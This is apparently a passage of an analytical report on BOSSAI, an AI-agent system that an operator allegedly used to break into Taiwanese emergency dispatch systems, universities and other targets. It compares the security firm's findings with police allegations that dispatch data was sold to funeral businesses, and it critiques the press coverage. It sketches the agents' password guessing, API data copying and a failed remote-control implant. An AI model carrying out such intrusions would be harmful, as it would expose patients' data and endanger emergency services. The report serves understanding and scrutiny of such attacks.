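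The case goes back four years before the March 2025 search of Pan's home, to early 2021, when nobody had agents like BOSSAI's. So the scheme alleged in 2026 did not need AI. AI agents may have helped the suspects find a way in sooner, or at all, but the data already had buyers, and a hacker had supplied them without using agents.

The 2025 case also shows why the number of hackers is a poor guide to how many people profited. The suspects included the heads of several funeral companies, a broker, two computer engineers and Pan. One of the engineers was surnamed Lin, but that is among the most common surnames in Taiwan, and nothing else connects the engineer with the Lin arrested in 2026.

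Families can sometimes recognise an unlicensed operator. An official of Taoyuan's civil affairs department, which regulates funeral businesses, told 詹 that a legal company will not ask a family to book public funeral facilities as though the family were arranging the funeral itself.

### The two accounts side by side

The table sets the main points of the two accounts next to each other. The right-hand column contains allegations.

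| Question | Acronis | Taiwanese authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran BOSSAI | One operator | Three suspects |
| Where | Hualien City | Searches in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan |
| Why | Unclear, presumably money | To sell OHCA data to funeral businesses |
| When | Observed for 12 days, probably in October | From April |
| Emergency systems entered in Taiwan | Taipei's dispatch system and a vendor's database | National Fire Agency and Taoyuan fire department |
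| Dispatch data | Case records with time, type, status and street | Real-time data with time, place and type |
| Targets abroad | Organisations in ten countries | Not part of the announced case |

Hualien is the most useful match. The county has about 1.4% of Taiwan's population, so if the three suspects were unconnected to BOSSAI's operator and lived in places picked at random, the chance that at least one lived there would be about 4%. The searches also covered the homes of people connected with the suspects. For eight unrelated people, the chance of at least one Hualien address would be about 11%. A coincidence is possible but unlikely, and the shared name and the attacks by AI agents on fire services make it even less likely.

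However, 張 does not say which person lived in Hualien. If it was one of the three suspects, that suspect is the obvious candidate for Acronis's operator, but if it was only an associate, the match is weaker.

The motives are compatible, though the alleged one is much narrower. Selling news of cardiac arrests would explain why the operator attacked emergency services, and perhaps why Taiwan was by far the most targeted country. It cannot explain the Thai universities or the Mexican telephone numbers, because a funeral business in Taoyuan would have no use for either. The operator may have had a steady source of income at home while looking for others abroad.

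The timing is also puzzling. Police arrested Su on 2 September, but if the researchers' 12 days of observation fell in October, the operation was still running several weeks later. An operator who worked only for Su would have had little reason to keep targeting emergency services after the arrest. The simplest explanation is that the operator had other customers, as in the Pan case. But the dispatch records on the server may predate the arrest, and by October the operator may have been working mainly on targets abroad.

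The descriptions of the data fit well, because they list nearly the same fields and case records can still reach a buyer within minutes.

The two accounts differ most on the victims. Taipei is missing from the authorities' list, and the difference is sharper at the National Fire Agency. The researchers saw only attempts to guess passwords there, but the three suspects had allegedly been taking data from the agency's systems since April, and someone who already has access does not normally need to guess passwords.

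There may be an ordinary explanation for this. The guesses may have come before the successful break-in, or after the suspects had lost their access. The agency also has more than one system. The Control Yuan's inquiry mentions dispatch and emergency-call apps that carry the National Fire Agency's name, although Kaohsiung's fire department built and ran them. So a break-in at "the National Fire Agency" could involve a system that has little to do with the login portal, and one shared system could hold calls from many cities.

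Taoyuan decided to tighten its system's connections, which suggests that the thieves took the data through a connection between two systems. The agents in Taipei likewise copied the records through an API. The two thefts may have used a similar method, but many systems exchange data this way.

### One operator with partners

Acronis's account of a single operator and the Bureau's account of three participants are easiest to reconcile if one suspect ran the agents and the others did different work. They could have found customers, maintained servers or delivered the data.

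BOSSAI's design makes such a division of labour plausible. BOSSAI depends on pasting by hand, so it is far too slow to alert a funeral business to each new call, but its agents would have been useful for finding a way into a dispatch system. After that, a short program with no language model could request new records every minute and forward those for cardiac arrests to customers. A partner could have run this program on another machine, where the researchers would not have seen it.

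The main evidence against this explanation is that the Bureau described all three suspects as setting up BOSSAI. But public statements often attribute an action to a whole group without separating each member's role, whereas an indictment would have to be more specific. Radar Digital notes that the authorities have not said what each suspect did.

### Several users of one system

Alternatively, all three suspects may have used BOSSAI, perhaps through one shared account. The police say all three have technical backgrounds, and people in different cities can log in to the same rented server. With a shared account, the command history would mix their commands, and researchers might mistake the three for one person.

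The overload of reports is evidence against there being three operators. Three people should have found the agents' output easier to manage, and at least one of them would probably have wanted software to pass on the results. The researchers also had the conversations with the agents, where different users would tend to differ in phrasing, spelling and working hours. They could have missed such differences, but analysts tend to look for them before expressing high confidence in a conclusion.

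Login records could largely settle the question. If people were typing from Hualien and Kaohsiung at the same moment, there were at least two users. If every session came from one place and the typing stopped for several hours each night, a single operator is much more likely. The researchers may have already checked this.

### More than one installation

The suspects may also have had a second copy of BOSSAI. This would best explain why the lists of victims differ, since one copy could have attacked Taipei and targets abroad and the other the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan. The system would have been easy to copy because much of it was open-source programs and written instructions, and the operator already rented several servers.

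So far the only evidence for this is the mismatch itself. One installation could also produce it if the attacks on Taoyuan took place in spring and their files were gone from the server by October. Or the Bureau may have named only the victims for which it had enough evidence to go to court.

The seized computers should help, because investigators could compare hashes of the files on them with hashes of Acronis's copy. If the agents' instructions are identical but the conversations are about different targets, that would point to a second installation. Identical conversations would mean that investigators and Acronis have been looking at the same installation.

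### Whether the name proves a connection

The Bureau might have borrowed the published name BOSSAI. Investigators who found AI agents on a suspect's computer could have assumed they were the system in the news. In that case there might be two unrelated groups, and the question of one operator or three would not arise.

A reason to doubt this is that 三立新聞網 reports the hackers called themselves "bossjy", which begins with the same four letters as BOSSAI. If they used that name before 4 November, "BOSSAI" was probably their own name for their system. The resemblance is not proof, because "boss" is a common word. Finding "bossjy" in the files that Acronis copied would be much better evidence, and so would finding a file named BOSSAI on a seized laptop, if the file could be reliably dated to before the publication.

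A partnership with one main operator seems the most likely explanation because it fits what both sides saw directly. It only partly explains the different victims, so it may also require a second machine or missing older files. Three equal users are less likely, and two unrelated groups are even less likely.

### Whether Acronis's work led to the arrests

None of the published accounts says that Acronis's work led to the arrests. The police say they worked from Su's arrest through the connection records to the three suspects, which took more than two months. Radar Digital covers both investigations in one article but notes only that the researchers published first.

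The investigators must have done most of the work behind the searches before the report appeared on 4 November. By the police's dates, the first searches took place on 10 November, and six days is very little time to identify several suspects in three regions, obtain warrants and organise the searches.

Publication may still have affected the timing, because it gave whoever ran BOSSAI a strong reason to wipe computers and phones. If a task force was nearly ready, it would have made sense to move quickly. But the date may also have been set weeks earlier.

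Acronis could also have helped privately before it published. The Taoyuan fire department did not say where its intelligence came from, so the source could have been Acronis, but a task force that was already studying the department's connection records is at least as likely. If the case goes to trial, prosecutors will have to explain where their digital evidence came from, and if a security company gave them a copy of the server, they would find it hard to leave that out.

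## How the press reported the findings

Most articles about BOSSAI restated Acronis's report. The Hacker News also checked the report for gaps and internal contradictions. No outlet appears to have verified the findings with evidence that Acronis did not supply.

Security sites wrote about a lone operator with 12 AI agents, while Taiwanese news outlets wrote about hackers who allegedly sold news of deaths to funeral businesses. Few articles mentioned both stories.

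### The first week

The security news site eSecurity Planet published Cerrudo's article on 4 November, the same day as Acronis's report. Its headline, about one hacker who used 12 AI agents to target Taiwan's emergency services, closely resembles a combination of Acronis's title and the one-line description on Acronis's page. "Target" is accurate, because the agents made no progress against several of the emergency services. The description under Cerrudo's headline is less exact and understates the harm. It lists universities and financial firms only as targets, although three universities and a lender lost data, and it calls the emergency records "exposed", although the agents had copied some of them.

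Swati Khandelwal's article for The Hacker News followed on 9 November and led with the theft of dispatch records from seven Taipei districts. This was a good choice, because it was the most serious confirmed theft in Taiwan. Acronis's summary starts with the mesh and never mentions the records, so a reporter who relied on it would have missed them. Khandelwal also wrote that the agents were aimed at hundreds of organisations and, in the next sentence, that they had reached about 10. The summary gives only the larger figure.

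The article's most useful addition was a table of five other emergency targets and the result for each, which makes Acronis's findings look much less dramatic. Four of the five rows list either no confirmed access or compromise, or a flaw that did not exist.

Khandelwal then compared Acronis's summary with its detailed account and found that they differed on whether the patient data had been stolen or only exposed. Khandelwal also noted that Acronis did not mention notifying the victims. Both observations could be made from the report alone, without access to the server.

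Khandelwal's check could show that two passages conflicted but not which was right, and it would have missed an error that the report made consistently. It was also incomplete, since The Hacker News filed the article under "Cyber Espionage", which matches Acronis's introduction but not its summary, where the company presumes that the operator wanted money.

Reyes restated the article on the site 0dayNews the same day. Reyes's piece opens with the word "Confirmed", but the only support in the next sentence is the researchers' own account, and the piece relies on one secondary report, according to its closing note. Under a standard notice below the piece, every factual claim is supposed to link to a primary source, such as a government agency or the affected vendor, but the only source linked for the BOSSAI findings is The Hacker News.

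Reyes still handled the uncertainty better than most, listing the unknowns under a separate heading, labeling analysis as such, and including Khandelwal's point about the patient data. Khandelwal's check therefore reached a second outlet's readers, but only because Reyes had worked from Khandelwal's article.

### The reports of 16 November

The Taiwanese reports of the criminal case contain nothing visibly drawn from Acronis. 三立新聞網, 詹 and 張 all wrote for their outlets' society pages, which cover crime, and treated the hacking as part of a story about the funeral trade. 三立新聞網 led with an unlicensed operator who always arrived first. 詹 began with how far funeral businesses would go to get customers, and 張 began with the prosecutors' case and the Taoyuan fire department's response.

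These reporters added details that the security press lacked, including suspects, an alleged buyer and a motive. 詹's report had the fullest official comment of the three, from the prosecutors' office, the city's civil affairs department and the fire department. Its page also links to the broadcaster's September 2025 story about hackers and funeral businesses in Kaohsiung, which shows that the trade in such data predates BOSSAI.

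But 詹 and 張 left out the universities in Thailand, the households in Mexico and, more surprisingly, Taipei, where the agents had copied records of ambulance calls.

Two Taiwanese headlines, 張's and that of 台灣大紀元, also present the sale of data to funeral businesses as fact, although the suspects had been neither tried nor convicted. Headlines have little room for qualifiers, and 張's text does use the word for "allegedly".

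### The claim that BOSSAI tried to paralyse services

At 11:48 that morning, 18 minutes after 三立新聞網's story, the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (商傳媒) published a round-up of AI security news on the portal yam News. *AI代理人資安威脅加劇 台灣緊急應變系統曾遭攻擊網鎖定* (2026) cites a bulletin from Security Affairs, a foreign security site. The round-up covers BOSSAI in two sentences, alongside data breaches at AI companies, research on breaking encryption keys, and a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

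Sun Media correctly reported that BOSSAI had targeted Taiwan's emergency response services, but its claim that the system tried to paralyse critical operations conflicts with Acronis's account of the attacker's purpose, which is to compromise as many organisations as possible, presumably for money. Khandelwal's list of what the agents did to emergency services includes scanning, guessing passwords and copying data, but no attempt to shut anything down.

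The agents tried and failed to plant a remote-control program at the dispatch technology vendor. If it had worked, the operator might have been able to disrupt the vendor's server. This is the best evidence of a plan to disrupt anything, but it is weak because attackers also install such programs to steal data. If the Taiwanese allegations are true, sabotage would also have reduced sales of dispatch records, because a stopped system produces no new ones.

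The claim is therefore probably wrong, though it is unclear whether the mistake began with Sun Media or with Security Affairs. Acronis's title may have contributed, since it refers to an "AI attack mesh" aimed at emergency services, and someone who read only the title could easily think the goal was to knock those services out. Sun Media also described the agents as able to fight in coordination, but the operator had to transfer text between them by hand.

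This error could mislead readers more than any other in the coverage. Readers who believe that an attacker tried to disable Taiwan's ambulance services are likely to suspect a hostile state rather than a person selling data.

### How the two strands stayed apart

The table covers five articles published after the Investigation Bureau's announcement or on the same day.

| Article | Names BOSSAI | Names Acronis | Reports the criminal case |
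|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Media, 16 November | Yes | No | No |
| 詹, 16 November | No | No | Yes |
| 張, 16 November | Yes | No | Yes |
| Radar Digital, 17 November | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lagonsin, 18 November | Yes | Yes | No |

Acronis published in English and the investigators' announcement was news mainly in Chinese, which probably explains some of the separation but can't explain all of it. 張 printed the name BOSSAI in Latin letters 12 days after Acronis's report went online, so a search for the name would probably have found the report. A crime reporter who already had a statement from the Bureau, a motive and a fire department to call may have seen no reason to search.

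On 17 November, Radar Digital published a short article by Daniel Walker linking the criminal investigation to Acronis's research. It opens with the investigation, then explains that Acronis had already described a system called BOSSAI. Most usefully, Walker warns that neither Acronis's findings nor the police statement proves that each of the three suspects took part in every episode. Without that warning, readers might have blamed the suspects for thefts from Thai universities that the Taiwanese authorities had not mentioned.

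Walker combined the two accounts but did little to check one against the other. The article mentions a single operator and three suspects without noting that the numbers conflict. It lists Hualien among the places searched but omits that Acronis had placed the operator in Hualien City. It says only that the copied call records came from Taiwan, so readers couldn't tell that the two accounts name different emergency systems.

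Lagonsin's article appeared in IT Brief New Zealand on 18 November, two weeks after Acronis's report and about 42 hours after 三立新聞網's article. It still describes one operator, whose most likely aim was financial gain, and does not mention the suspects or the funeral businesses, so it was not a full account of what was publicly known by then.

The article's reliance on Acronis helps explain the omission. Nearly every paragraph restates Acronis's account, and the last quotes its research unit. Lagonsin may also have written the article before the arrests became public. It is unusually detailed for a restatement, including the false-positive rate, the Honduran computer and the number of rows taken from a Thai university, and it gives a good deal of space to the agents' mistakes. But it leaves out the total of about 10 organisations reached, and repeats both of Acronis's versions of what happened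 to the patient data without noting that they differ.

### The headlines against the report

Cerrudo and Lagonsin both mentioned 12 agents in their headlines. Acronis did count 12, but only nine were active in the period it examined, as Lagonsin notes in the article. IT Brief's wording, "used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks", is also imprecise because some of the agents built and maintained servers rather than attacking anyone. "Built a system of 12 AI agents" would have been accurate. The Hacker News avoided the problem by leaving the number out of its headline.

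Lagonsin's account of the number of victims is a more serious problem. Acronis writes that the operator "targeted" hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, but Lagonsin writes in the first sentence that the operator carried out cyber attacks against them. The agents are known to have attacked only about 25 organisations.

The word "steal" in The Hacker News' headline is accurate. It refers to the dispatch records, which the agents copied out of Taipei's system. Data on the patient platform was only exposed, but the headline does not mention that platform.

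"One hacker" fairly summarised Acronis's view on 4 November, but that view was always a judgement, however confident. Khandelwal's text kept the researchers' statement of confidence, whereas Reyes wrote "Confirmed: a single attacker". After 16 November, any headline about one attacker should at least have mentioned the three suspects.

The articles' illustrations were less reliable than their text. IT Brief's showed a masked criminal with a hospital and a university, according to its image description, though Lagonsin names no hospital among the victims. eSecurity Planet showed a hooded figure controlling a network of agents, which happened to resemble how BOSSAI worked. Reyes's article carried an AI-generated image with a caption stating that it was not evidence of the incident. 張 used a picture supplied by the Investigation Bureau.

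### Whether any outlet verified the findings

Reporters could have checked the findings without a copy of the server, for example by asking Taipei's fire department whether its patient platform had been open without a login, or asking one of the Thai universities whether its logs showed the theft. Reyes, Radar Digital and Lagonsin report no reply from any of the organisations that Acronis described as victims. Lagonsin's closing quotation comes from Acronis, so it adds nothing to the evidence.

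詹's reporting came closest to being independent, but it covered the criminal case. The Taoyuan fire department's comments give some support to the claim that Taoyuan had a problem, but they cannot confirm Acronis's findings, which include no confirmed theft there.

The organisations may have refused to comment, particularly while police were investigating, but a reporter could still have reported the refusal. As it is, readers can't tell whether Taipei's fire department disputes Acronis's account, accepts it, or was never asked.
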